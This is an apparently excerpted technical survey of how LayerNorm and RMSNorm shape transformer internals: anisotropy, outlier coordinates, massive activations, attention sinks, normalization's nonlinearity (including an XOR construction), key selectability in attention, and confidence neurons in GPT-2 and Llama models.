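A gain can enlarge a direction that tokens already share, but it cannot create one by itself. Suppose one coordinate equals 3 for every token and the other 767 are 1 or −1 at random. The average cosine between tokens is then 9/776, or about 0.01, and a gain of 10 on the shared coordinate raises it to 0.54. If every coordinate is instead equally likely to be positive or negative, enlarging one makes some pairs of tokens more similar and others more opposite, so the average cosine stays at 0.

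The effect of the gains and shifts depends on where normalization is applied. BERT and RoBERTa are post-norm models, so their gains and shifts act on the residual stream itself. In a pre-norm model, they change only the copy that a block takes as input. RMSNorm has no shift, but a bias in any block can still add a constant vector to the stream. The same formula then applies, with the stream's squared length in place of $d$.

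### Outlier coordinates in BERT and RoBERTa

The first explanations, published between 2020 and 2022, mostly concern these post-norm models, which are now of historical interest. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for coordinates whose LayerNorm gain and shift were both far from average in many layers, and found two in BERT-base. Setting a coordinate's gain and shift to zero makes that coordinate zero for every token. Luo and colleagues' clipping did the same, but this method does it in every layer of the running model.

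In RoBERTa, zeroing the 24 parameters of one outlier coordinate raised the loss on masked words from 1.99 to 5.23, and zeroing all 48 outlier parameters raised it to 7.85. Zeroing 48 randomly chosen parameters raised it only to 2.00. Kovaleva and colleagues also found that zeroing the outlier parameters made the vectors relatively uniform, and concluded that these parameters were the likely cause of BERT's anisotropy.

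The experiment shows that gain and shift maintained the outliers in these trained models, which fits the calculation above, but it does not show that the models needed the outliers. Kovaleva and colleagues found that removing both outliers from BERT lowered its accuracy on MNLI, a sentence-inference task, by 27.9 percentage points when done after fine-tuning, but by only 1.4 when done before. GPT-2, a pre-norm model, had similar outliers in the output weights of its feed-forward blocks, so they can also occur in parameters outside LayerNorm.

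Luo and colleagues traced the outliers to the positional embeddings, the learned vectors that encode each token's position. In BERT, only the embedding for the first position had the outlier, yet it appeared in all tokens after the first LayerNorm. In RoBERTa, the shift for coordinate 588 was among the two largest in every layer. When Luo and colleagues trained RoBERTa without positional embeddings, no outliers appeared. But that model had a validation perplexity of 354.0, compared with 4.3 for the model with positional embeddings, so the outliers may have been absent because it had learned so little.

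Another explanation links the outliers to word frequency. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) found that, in BERT, a token's frequency in the training data correlated much more strongly with the size of its outlier coordinates than with the size of its other coordinates. Removing the outliers also erased the vertical stripes in BERT's attention maps, which appear when many tokens attend to the same special token or punctuation mark.

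These frequency results are correlations, although the paper's title implies causation. Puccetti and colleagues also found two similar coordinates in a vision transformer, which has no word frequencies to encode. Removing both lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 92.5% to 84.9%. Position, frequency and LayerNorm's parameters can all be part of the explanation. A positional embedding can supply the large value, LayerNorm's gain and shift can spread it to all tokens and layers, and the model can then learn to encode frequency in that coordinate.

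### Anisotropy outside language, and the role of attention

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested whether rare words could be the main cause of anisotropy. They measured the average cosine similarity between vectors in models that read characters or bytes, and in models for speech and images. All character-level models were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer, and every layer of every speech model had an average of at least 0.2. Vision transformers varied, and one, MiT, was isotropic.

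Most convolutional networks in the comparison were isotropic too. BatchNorm could account for some of these results, because subtracting the batch mean removes a shared direction. But ConvNeXt, which uses LayerNorm instead of BatchNorm, was also isotropic, which suggests that LayerNorm does not produce anisotropy on its own. The comparison with language models is loose, however, because each vector in these networks represents a whole image rather than one token.

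Godey and colleagues also asked whether a common drift explains the anisotropy. For each model, they tested whether layers with a longer average vector had a higher average cosine. They found such a correlation in most transformers that read word pieces, but not in some speech models or most convolutional networks. (For image models, the first version of the work, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2023), had reported the opposite pattern, with a correlation in some convolutional networks and none in transformers.)

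By the identity above, a high average cosine $A$ always means that the tokens share a direction, even if $A$ does not correlate with the length of the average vector across layers. If all vectors in a layer have length $L$, the average vector has length $L\sqrt A$, so changes in $L$ from layer to layer can hide the effect of changes in $A$.

One proposed cause is attention. In one experiment, researchers added the same random vector to all the inputs of an untrained BERT block. The outputs were slightly more similar to one another than the inputs, whatever the vector's length, and a longer vector made the attention weights more concentrated. As a BERT model trained, the average query and average key in a head tended to drift along the same line, in the same or opposite directions, while attention became more concentrated. A shared direction can thus help attention pick out a few tokens.

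The untrained block has gains of 1 and shifts of 0, so LayerNorm's parameters cannot have caused the increase in similarity. But the block also contains a feed-forward network, whose activation function can add a constant component, so the test does not isolate the effect of attention. The idealized models of attention described earlier are better evidence that attention contributes, because in them averaging alone makes tokens more similar.

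### What RMSNorm does to a spike

The outliers in BERT and RoBERTa affect nearly every token. In current language models, the largest values, called massive activations, occur in a few coordinates of a few "spike tokens", most often the first token of the text.

Suppose a spike token in a model of width 4,096 has two coordinates at 1,000, while the other 4,094 are 1 or −1 at random. Its root mean square is

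$$\sqrt{\frac{2\cdot1000^2+4094}{4096}}\approx22.1 .$$

RMSNorm turns the large values into about 45 and the others into about ±0.045. If a second token has the same two large values but independent signs elsewhere, the cosine between the two is about

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{2{,}004{,}094}\approx0.998 .$$

RMSNorm leaves this cosine unchanged, but its division reduces the distance between the two vectors from about 90 to about 4. Two ordinary tokens, with all coordinates at 1 or −1, remain about 90 apart after normalization. The next block therefore receives almost the same vector for every spike token but distinct vectors for ordinary tokens.

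Spike tokens barely affect the average cosine because they are rare. If 1% of tokens have such spikes, only one pair in 10,000 consists of two spike tokens. But they can have a large effect on measures that weight tokens by squared length. One spike token in the example has as much squared length as 489 ordinary ones, so in a short text it can make the table of vectors look nearly one-dimensional. Anisotropy across all tokens and massive activations in a few are different phenomena, and evidence about one does not establish the cause of the other.

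### How feed-forward blocks create and cancel spikes

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, by Sun and colleagues, traces massive activations through seven Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add enormous values to a few coordinates of the residual stream. Residual connections carry these values through most of the network, because the middle blocks typically add amounts two to three orders of magnitude smaller to those coordinates. One or a few late blocks then cancel the massive activations by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the massive activations appear at block 4 of 64 and disappear at block 62. In Qwen3 8B, they appear at block 14 of 72, and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them.

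The early blocks are feed-forward blocks of a type called SwiGLU, which computes

$$f(h)=W_{\text{down}}\bigl(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot W_{\text{up}}h\bigr),$$

where $h$ is the normalized input and $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)=z/(1+e^{-z})$, which is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive. Sun and colleagues found that for spike tokens in Llama 2 7B, SiLU left its input almost unchanged. The block then multiplies two linear functions of $h$ together, so each output coordinate $k$ is a quadratic function $h^\top S_kh$ with a symmetric matrix $S_k$. In the spike coordinates, one eigenvalue $\lambda$ of this matrix is far larger than the rest. With $s$ for its unit eigenvector and $\varphi$ for the angle between $s$ and $h$,

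$$f(h)_k\approx\lambda\,(s\cdot h)^2=\lambda\,d\cos^2\varphi .$$

The last formula in the paper omits the square on the cosine and has $\sqrt d$ instead of $d$. RMSNorm gives every $h$ the same length, apart from the gain, so the result depends only on the angle. At width 4,096, a random direction gives about $\lambda$ on average, while a direction with a cosine of 0.9 gives about 3,300 times as much. The spike coordinates share nearly the same trigger direction $s$, so they rise together in nearly fixed proportions.

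The first token reaches this direction because it can attend only to itself. Every attention head gives that token a weight of 1, so early attention blocks apply the same linear map to the first token of every text. When Sun and colleagues placed each vocabulary item first, at least 98% became spike tokens in all seven models. Periods and line breaks can also become spike tokens later in a text. Their embeddings are nearly parallel to the vector of RMSNorm gains. This makes the embeddings unusually long after normalization and leads many heads to make these tokens attend mostly to themselves.

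In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that RMSNorm's gains contribute to massive activations. In Qwen3-4B, these activations arise in a single layer, where the first token's squared length is concentrated in coordinates with large gains. RMSNorm's output is therefore much longer for the first token than for the others. When they examined RMSNorm and the feed-forward block after it separately, they found that the feed-forward block was the main source of the massive activations and that RMSNorm affected their size.

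Researchers still disagree about the details of the amplifier. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) rejects the assumption that SiLU is nearly the identity, and reports that a single input coordinate of the feed-forward block controls whether the spike appears. *Bug or Feature²* describes similar spikes without SwiGLU, in a small GPT-type model with ordinary two-layer feed-forward blocks. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models and found that the largest activation was 3,818 with SwiGLU, 3,369 with a standard two-layer block, and 637 when attention layers replaced all the feed-forward blocks.

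### From spikes to attention sinks

Attention weights sum to 1, so a head must assign all of its weight even when no token has useful information. Many heads put most of that weight on the first token, which is then called an attention sink.

Massive activations make it easy for a head to form a sink. A head computes a token's key by multiplying its normalized vector by a matrix $W_K$. In the example above, the two large coordinates hold 99.8% of the squared length after RMSNorm, so the key is close to 45 times the sum of two rows of $W_K$ and is almost the same for every spike token in every text. Sun and colleagues found that the keys of spike tokens usually occupy only one or two dimensions. In heads with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so the spike token receives most of the attention.

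Sun and colleagues then tested whether sinks can occur without spikes. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-type models, changing one part of the design or training at a time. Their sink ratio is the share of attention heads in which some position in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30% of the attention on average.

| Model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
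| Pre-norm baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Normalization on both sides of each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but with input normalization only on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Learned gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |

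The three changes to the normalization shrink the spikes by factors of 7 to 42, but the sinks remain. Normalizing a block's output prevents the block from adding a huge value in one step. With gains of 1, an output coordinate cannot exceed $\sqrt{4096}=64$, so a value of 520 would need contributions from at least nine blocks. DynamicTanh applies a bounded function to each coordinate separately, so a large coordinate cannot shrink the others as it does in RMSNorm. The DynamicTanh model still used the first token as a sink and had more sinks than the baseline. Sinks therefore do not depend on massive activations or on RMSNorm's treatment of them.

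The gate removes most of both phenomena. It depends on the current token's representation and can turn down a head's output, which gives the model another way to silence a head. Gates that did not depend on that representation left most of the sinks in place. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) also reports that gating weakens both phenomena in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, where it lowered the peak coordinate from 643.0 to 157.4.

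The model trained without loss at early positions seems to separate the two in the opposite way, with spikes ten times as large but fewer sinks. This evidence is weaker because the sink ratio uses texts of only 64 tokens, and this model had no training loss at positions that early. It might still have sinks in longer texts.

### Why training makes spikes so large

In a pre-norm model, making a spike larger soon stops affecting the normalized input to later blocks. If the two coordinates in the example grew from 1,000 to 10,000, RMSNorm would still turn them into about 45. The enormous values are therefore hard to explain by their effect on the forward pass.

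Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the reason in the backward pass. An attention sink receives attention from many later tokens, so during training it also receives gradients from them. If $a_{ts}$ is the attention that token $t$ pays to token $s$, and $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for token $t$, the gradient for the value vector of token $s$ is $\sum_t a_{ts}g_t$. In several pretrained models, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 positions.

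RMSNorm divides gradients by the token's root mean square, as the Jacobian derived earlier implies. The spike token in the example has a root mean square 22 times that of an ordinary token, so gradients passing back through the normalization are about 22 times weaker. Chen and colleagues argue that training enlarges the activations in response to concentrated gradients. They tested this by reducing the gradients on the path through the value vectors. Massive activations became much weaker while the sinks remained, even in a control that changed only the backward pass. This is the most direct evidence that RMSNorm's division promotes spikes during training.

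*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) supports part of this account. When the researchers removed large coordinates one at a time, the product of the gradient's length and the token's root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. The gradient's length therefore varies roughly inversely with the token's overall length, and the largest coordinate matters only through its contribution to that length.

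Their experiments also show that weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, limits the spikes. Spike size peaked at a value roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay coefficient, and without decay they observed no peak. Consistent with this, the largest activation in Sun and colleagues' model without weight decay was three times the baseline's.

### How far normalization is responsible

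He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, removed first the trainable gains and then the normalization layers themselves. They measured outliers by a kurtosis. If $s_j$ is the root mean square of coordinate $j$ over many tokens, it is

$$\mathrm{Kurt}=\frac{\frac1d\sum_j s_j^4}{\bigl(\frac1d\sum_j s_j^2\bigr)^2},$$

which equals 1 when all coordinates have the same size and $d$ when a single coordinate holds everything.

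Trainable gains and shifts, which Kovaleva et al. held responsible for outliers in BERT, are not necessary for outliers in general. In pre-norm models with 130 million parameters, outliers developed with LayerNorm, RMSNorm and an RMSNorm without a gain, which had the highest kurtosis. Outliers also appeared in post-norm models. He et al. describe the rise in kurtosis from initialization as more than four orders of magnitude, but at width 768 their definition allows a factor of at most 768.

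Removing the normalization layers had a much larger effect. He et al. kept training stable without them by scaling down each block's contribution to the stream and normalizing the queries and keys. In models with 7 billion parameters, kurtosis exceeded 600 with pre-norm and stayed below 10 in the new design, with about the same training loss. In the new design with 1.2 billion parameters, kurtosis still rose to about 20. Since the new design made several changes at once and usually kept a normalization inside attention, these results do not isolate the effect of normalization's division.

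The optimizer also matters. In a 125-million-parameter model with LayerNorm, replacing AdamW with SOAP lowered the average kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1. AdamW gives each weight its own step size, which singles out the coordinate axes, while SOAP first rotates the weights to a different set of axes. RMSNorm without a gain has no preferred axes, so it cannot be the reason outliers fall on individual coordinates. According to McClendon and colleagues, Elhage and colleagues (2023) had ruled out LayerNorm as the cause of this alignment and attributed it to Adam. McClendon and colleagues also report that three training runs of the same Pythia model, with different random seeds, had no top-three spike coordinates in common.

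A low kurtosis does not prove that the vectors are spread out, however. We could rotate the two spike tokens from the earlier example so that their large shared component has the same size, about 22, in all 4,096 coordinates. The outlier coordinates would disappear and the kurtosis would fall to nearly 1, but the cosine between the tokens would still be 0.998. He and colleagues make the connection exact for any table $X$ with $n$ tokens as rows, scaled so that its squared entries average 1:

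$$n^2d\cdot\mathrm{Kurt}+\sum_{i\ne j}(X^\top X)_{ij}^2=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}(XX^\top)_{\alpha\beta}^2 .$$

When tokens are similar, the right side is large, so the left side must be large too. Either outlier coordinates or correlations between coordinates can make the left side large. In models trained with AdamW, outlier coordinates and high token similarity tended to occur together. In one layer of a 1.2-billion-parameter pre-norm model, kurtosis peaked above 1,000 and the average similarity between tokens peaked above 0.8.

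Most of these explanations are compatible because they explain different things. Feed-forward blocks compute the spikes in a trained model, the gradient account offers a reason why training would enlarge them, and the optimizer influences which axes they use. Attention can make token vectors more similar without any of these effects. The explanations conflict on narrower points, such as whether SiLU acts as the identity and whether LayerNorm's learned parameters are a general cause of outliers. Results from the models without gains contradict the claim about LayerNorm.

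None of the experiments shows that normalization is necessary for anisotropy, and attention sinks can form without it, as they do in the DynamicTanh model. The evidence that normalization has an influence is strongest for massive activations, which shrink greatly after removing the normalization before each block or adding one after the block. Even there, normalization is only one contributor, since a gate on attention or a different optimizer can suppress the outliers without removing LayerNorm or RMSNorm.

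## What a network can compute with the normalization itself

Dividing a vector by its own length is nonlinear, so LayerNorm and RMSNorm can provide some of the nonlinearity that networks usually get from activation functions such as ReLU. With enough normalization layers, an otherwise linear network can separate classes that no linear classifier can. In language models, the division also affects which tokens an attention head can select, and some neurons change the model's confidence by increasing the divisor.

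### Two curves from one division

RMSNorm is nonlinear, since it returns the same output for $x$ and $2x$, whereas a linear map would double its output. Adding a bias to a linear map can't reproduce RMSNorm either, because the map would still keep equally spaced points on a line equally spaced. Dividing (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1) by their lengths changes their first coordinates to 0, 0.71 and 0.89, so the gaps between them, which were both 1, become 0.71 and 0.19.

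Suppose a bias gives every point the same height $h>0$. Dividing by the length then gives

$$(x,h)\;\mapsto\;\left(\frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2+h^2}},\;\frac{h}{\sqrt{x^2+h^2}}\right).$$

The first output is an S-shaped function of $x$ that rises from −1 to 1. The second is a bump that equals 1 at $x=0$ and falls towards 0 on both sides. A larger $h$ makes both curves wider. The bump has the same value at $x$ and $-x$, so it folds the line at 0.

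### The XOR problem

XOR is a standard test of whether a network is nonlinear. Class A consists of the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), and class B of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both classes have the mean (0.5, 0.5). A linear function therefore has the same average over each class, so it can't be higher at both A points than at both B points, and no straight line separates the classes.

*On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* solves the problem with one normalization. The construction rotates the points 45 degrees counterclockwise, moves each vertically to height 0.5, divides it by its length and reads off the new height.

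| Point | Class | After rotation | At height 0.5 | After division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | A | (0, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | A | (0, 1.41) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | B | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.5) | (0.82, 0.58) |
| (0, 1) | B | (−0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.5) | (−0.82, 0.58) |

Before the division, the points lie on a horizontal line in the order B, A, B, so no single threshold can separate the two classes. The division folds this line at its center. Class A ends up at height 1 and class B at about 0.58, so a height threshold of 0.8 separates them.

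LayerNorm needs three neurons for this, because centering removes one dimension. A linear map can place the point $(x,h)$ at $x\,e_1+h\,e_2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the vectors that spanned LayerNorm's circle in the three-dimensional example. LayerNorm then maps class A to (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) and class B to (1.41, −0.59, −0.82) and (−0.59, 1.41, −0.82), so the third coordinate separates the classes.

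The paper's general proof that LayerNorm is nonlinear uses the share of the total squared spread that lies within the classes. Linear maps cannot lower this share below a minimum that depends on the data. The proof shows that, under a mild condition on the data, a LayerNorm between two linear maps can lower it further. For the XOR points, the minimum is 1, and the construction above lowers the share to 0.

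BatchNorm cannot separate the XOR points this way because all examples in a batch share its statistics, so it acts on the batch as an affine map.

### Fitting any labels by repeated folding

A network can repeat the fold over several layers. *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* proves that for any $m$ distinct samples with any labels, a network of linear layers and LayerNorm exists that classifies them all correctly. It needs only three neurons per layer and a number of LayerNorm layers proportional to $m$.

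For two classes, the construction first projects the samples onto a line, in a direction that keeps distinct samples apart. It then takes the leftmost sample and the next sample of the same class, shifts the line so that their midpoint is at 0, and sets the height $h$ to half the distance between them. After the division, both samples have a height of 0.71, so they merge when the heights become positions on a new line. Any other samples that merge in the same fold lie between these two, so they all belong to the other class.

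Suppose four samples at 0, 1, 2 and 3 belong to classes A, B, A and B. The first fold brings the A samples at 0 and 2 together at 0.71 and moves the B samples to 1 and 0.45, so the order is now B, A, B. The second fold brings the B samples together at 0.71 and moves the A samples to 0.998, so a threshold can now separate the classes.

Each fold reduces the number of distinct points by at least one, so two classes need at most $m-2$ folds. With more classes, the samples between a pair can belong to different classes, and a fold might merge them. An extra normalization before a fold prevents this, and $2m$ LayerNorm layers are always enough.

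The theorem shows what a network can represent. It does not show that training would find the required weights, which the construction chooses by looking up the labels, or how the network would classify new examples. The construction can also require very precise arithmetic. If the first pair is 0.001 apart, two samples at distances 1 and 2 from that pair's midpoint end up at heights of 0.0005 and 0.00025. The paper describes its capacity results as very loose.

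### What such networks learn in practice

The same paper tested whether training can exploit this nonlinearity by using CIFAR-10 images with random labels, which a network can fit only by memorizing. A linear classifier reached 18.51% accuracy on the training images, while networks with 256 neurons per layer and no nonlinearity except LayerNorm reached 55.85%. On MNIST with random labels, the linear classifier reached 15.38% and the LayerNorm networks 19.44%. Replacing LayerNorm with BatchNorm gave no improvement over a linear classifier on either dataset.

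These accuracies are well below the 100% that the theorem allows, but the theorem's network would be extremely deep. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the bound is 100,000 LayerNorm layers.

Splitting a layer into groups and normalizing each separately makes the layer more nonlinear, because each group has its own normalization scale. With 32 groups of eight neurons, an eight-layer network fitted all the random labels on both datasets. Groups of two neurons did much worse. Normalizing two values preserves only which one was larger, as in a BatchNorm batch of two examples.

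The researchers also removed every ReLU from a residual network and trained it on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels. Test accuracy was 39.3% with BatchNorm, 62.9% with LayerNorm, and 86.7% when the channels at each image position were normalized in 16 separate groups of eight. Grouping helped much less in networks that kept their usual activation functions. It raised a translation model's BLEU score from 35.01 to 35.23 and a small vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.81% to 89.26%.

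The learned geometry is visible in toy networks, whose two basic operations correspond to the two curves above. On a circle of radius 1, multiplying the first coordinate by 5 and normalizing moves most points near the left or right end. For example, (0.71, 0.71) goes to (0.98, 0.20). If the first coordinate represented temperature, this would approximately sort the points into hot and cold. Adding 2 to the first coordinate and normalizing instead maps both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (1, 0), while (0, 1) goes to (0.89, 0.45). This groups the two extremes and separates them from moderate temperatures.

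Researchers trained a network with three neurons per layer to separate two interleaved spirals. Its only nonlinearity was division by the vector's length, which it applied twice. The network rearranged the spirals into a cap of one class surrounded by a ring of the other, which a plane could separate almost completely. A deeper network learned to fold a sphere with eight regions, where neighboring regions belonged to opposite classes, until the classes were nearly separable. In both cases the loss fell suddenly several times. One suggested reason is that just before a fold closes, a small change in the weights can move points quickly from one side of the circle to the other.

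Language models have other nonlinear functions, so these experiments do not show that the models use LayerNorm to fold data. There is more specific evidence about two other effects of normalization, one in attention and one at the model's output.

### Keys that attention cannot select

In an attention head, a token's score is the inner product of the query and the token's key. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* combines the key matrix with the query, so the keys in its analysis are the normalized token vectors.

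Some sets of keys contain one that no query can select. Suppose a key $k$ is a weighted average of other keys $k_i$, with nonnegative weights $w_i$ that sum to 1. For every query $q$,

$$q\cdot k=\sum_i w_i\,(q\cdot k_i)\le\max_i\, q\cdot k_i .$$

The score of $k$ is a weighted average of the other scores, so it can never exceed the highest of them. The convex hull of the other keys is the set of all their weighted averages. If $k$ is in the interior of this hull, its score is strictly below the highest one for every nonzero query.

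For example, the key (1, 1) lies inside the triangle whose corners are the keys (4, 0), (0, 4) and (−4, −4). Even with the query (1, 1), which points in the same direction, this key scores only 2, while (4, 0) and (0, 4) each score 4.

Giving the keys equal lengths solves this problem. RMSNorm changes the corners to (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41) and (−1, −1) and leaves (1, 1) unchanged. The query (1, 1) now gives scores of 1.41, 1.41 and −2 to the corners and 2 to the key (1, 1). In general, when keys have equal lengths, a query that points in the same direction as one of them gives that key the highest score.

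In a four-layer GPT-2-type model trained on Wikipedia with only eight coordinates per vector, 51.0%, 32.2%, 34.7% and 36.8% of the keys in the four layers were unselectable without the division by the standard deviation. Including the division reduced all four figures to zero and lowered the training and test losses. In a model with LayerNorm, between 22% and 45% of the token vectors would have been unselectable if attention had used them before normalization.

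The problem is unusually common at a width of eight because up to 1,024 tokens share an eight-dimensional space. In $d$ dimensions, if there are at most $d+1$ points in general position, none lies inside the convex hull of the others. Consistent with this, the paper reports that the effects of LayerNorm's geometry are mainly visible in small models.

The analysis also leaves out the learned gain and shift, but these barely affect the argument. If $G$ is the diagonal matrix of gains, then $q\cdot Gk=(Gq)\cdot k$, so a different query can compensate for any nonzero gains. The shift adds the same number to every key's score, which doesn't change the attention weights.

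The key matrix is a more serious complication. A head in a large model typically maps each token vector to a key with far fewer coordinates, such as 128 instead of 4,096, and these keys can differ in length. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) all have length 1. If the key matrix discards the third coordinate, the keys are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 0). The last is the average of the other two, so no query can give it a higher score than both. LayerNorm before attention therefore guarantees that a head can select any token only if the key matrix preserves enough of each vector. Normalizing each head's keys would restore the guarantee.

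### Attending to every token equally

LayerNorm's centering can help an attention head give all tokens the same weight. Every centered key is perpendicular to the uniform vector, whose entries are all equal, so a query along that vector gives every key a score of 0. The head then computes a plain average of the tokens.

*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* tested this with a task that requires such an average. A one-layer, single-head transformer with eight-dimensional vectors had to identify the most frequent of 20 token types in sequences of 50 tokens. Over ten random seeds, the models with centering learned to point their queries along the uniform vector. The models without centering also learned the task but needed three times as many training steps.

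Learned gains change the direction of this query. LayerNorm's outputs are then perpendicular to the vector with entries $1/\gamma_j$, as derived earlier, so a query along that vector gives every key the same score. A head with its own key matrix can form such a query only if the matrix preserves that direction.

Equal attention does not require centering, because a zero query gives every key the same score under any normalization. The experiment shows that centering can make equal attention easier to learn in a very small model. The paper suggests that wider models find other solutions.

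### How a neuron can turn down every logit

At the output of a language model, the normalization scale affects all the logits at once. Some neurons in the last feed-forward block, called confidence neurons or entropy neurons, have little direct influence on individual logits but a large influence on this scale. (Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens.) A neuron here is one entry in the block's hidden layer, and it adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream.

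Let $x$ be the final stream vector without the neuron's contribution, and let $W_U$ be the unembedding matrix with RMSNorm's gains folded into it. Suppose the neuron adds a vector $a$ that is perpendicular to $x$ and that the unembedding almost ignores, so $W_Ua\approx0$. The logits are then

$$\frac{\sqrt d\;W_U(x+a)}{\|x+a\|}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\|a\|^2/\|x\|^2}}\cdot\frac{\sqrt d\;W_Ux}{\|x\|}.$$

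The second factor is the vector of logits without the neuron. The first is a number below 1 that multiplies all of them.

Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. If $a$ is as long as $x$, the logits become 2.83, 1.41 and 0, and the probabilities 77%, 19% and 5%. The ranking stays the same, but the entropy rises from 0.64 to 0.95 bits. Raising the sampling temperature has the same effect.

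With LayerNorm, the final shift also adds a constant to each logit, and this constant does not shrink when the scale rises. The ranking of the logits can therefore change slightly even if the unembedding ignores $a$.

### Evidence for the mechanism

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons with long output vectors that had nearly the same effect on every logit. An equal change to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, but weight decay penalizes long output vectors during training, which suggests that these neurons serve some purpose.

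The unembedding matrix of GPT-2 Small maps the 768 coordinates of the residual stream to 50,257 logits. Its singular values drop almost to zero after about the 755th, so around a dozen directions in the stream hardly affect the logits, even though there are enough outputs for all 768 to matter. Stolfo and colleagues found that the confidence neurons write almost exclusively to these directions. By comparison, the component of a random 768-dimensional vector in a given set of 12 directions would have only about an eighth of the vector's length.

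They then measured how much of each neuron's effect passes through the normalization scale. They set the neuron's activation to its average value and recorded the absolute change in the model's loss. They repeated the measurement with the scale frozen at its original value. If $T$ is the average change with the scale recomputed and $F$ the average change with the scale frozen, the share that depends on the scale is $1-F/T$. (This is not a strict division into parts, because the two effects of a neuron can partly cancel.)

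Freezing the normalization scale made no significant difference to the effect of 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, but it substantially reduced the effect of the six confidence neurons. The reduction was about 80% for the confidence neurons of GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% for those of the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. The type of normalization does not explain this difference, since both groups include LayerNorm and RMSNorm models. Any method that keeps the scale fixed when assigning parts of a logit to neurons would miss most of the confidence neurons' effect in the first three models.

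*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the strongest confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium stop working when LayerNorm is removed.

It is unclear why training leaves part of the unembedding almost unused. Stolfo and colleagues compared the unembeddings of two versions of Pythia 160M and found smaller singular values in the one trained with dropout, especially among the last ten or so. They suggest that dropout encourages confidence neurons to form, but they compared only one pair of models and did not compare the neurons themselves.

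### Hedging against confident mistakes

The strongest confidence neuron examined in GPT-2 Small, number 2378 in the last block, reduces the loss on confident errors. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average, loss fell slightly on tokens the model predicted correctly and rose on tokens where it was confident but wrong. In one web text, the model was nearly certain that "otherapy" would follow "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the loss when another token came instead.

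Neuron 2378 is especially active when text repeats itself. GPT-2 Small has induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model sequences of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. Its predictions became much more confident in the second half, and the neuron limited this increase in confidence. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first half, entropy fell by up to 70%. For repeated six-token phrases in ordinary web text, the reduction was at most 20%.

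Forcing the most important induction head to attend only to the first token lowered the neuron's average activation during the repeated text from about 9 to about 4, so the head helps to activate it. Other confidence neurons had smaller effects, and capping two of them raised entropy slightly. Some neurons in the same study regulate confidence without relying on the normalization scale. They change the logits directly, in proportion to how common each token is, which moves the prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies.

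### Later work on RMSNorm models

The induction results suggest that confidence neurons may make a model less likely to copy its context. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Copying Modulation* on five models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which use RMSNorm. Their prompts contradicted facts the models had learned. One prompt stated that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, then repeated the sentence without its last word. The researchers set each confidence neuron's activation to its average and recorded whether the model's answer came from the prompt, from its training or from neither.

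Averaging out the neurons made copying from the prompt more common, but few answers changed. In Phi-1.5, 2.5% of the answers that had come from neither the prompt nor training switched to the one in the prompt, compared with 0.3% for random sets of neurons. Among answers that had come from training, 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2% for random sets. Tighidet and colleagues cite a score of 6.2% for Llama 3 8B as similar evidence. The result is less distinctive in Mistral 7B, where averaging out the neurons changed more answers than averaging out about 91% of random sets did.

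This experiment does not test the scale mechanism, because the models always chose the token with the highest logit, and dividing all logits by the same positive number cannot change which one is highest. In Llama 3 and Mistral, whose RMSNorm has no shift, the changed answers must come from the neurons' small direct influence on individual logits. Tighidet and colleagues also found that the neurons they selected in Llama 3 8B had shorter output vectors than the other neurons, unlike the confidence neurons in GPT-2. The Llama 2 measurement by Stolfo and colleagues remains the clearest evidence that the scale mechanism operates in a model with RMSNorm.

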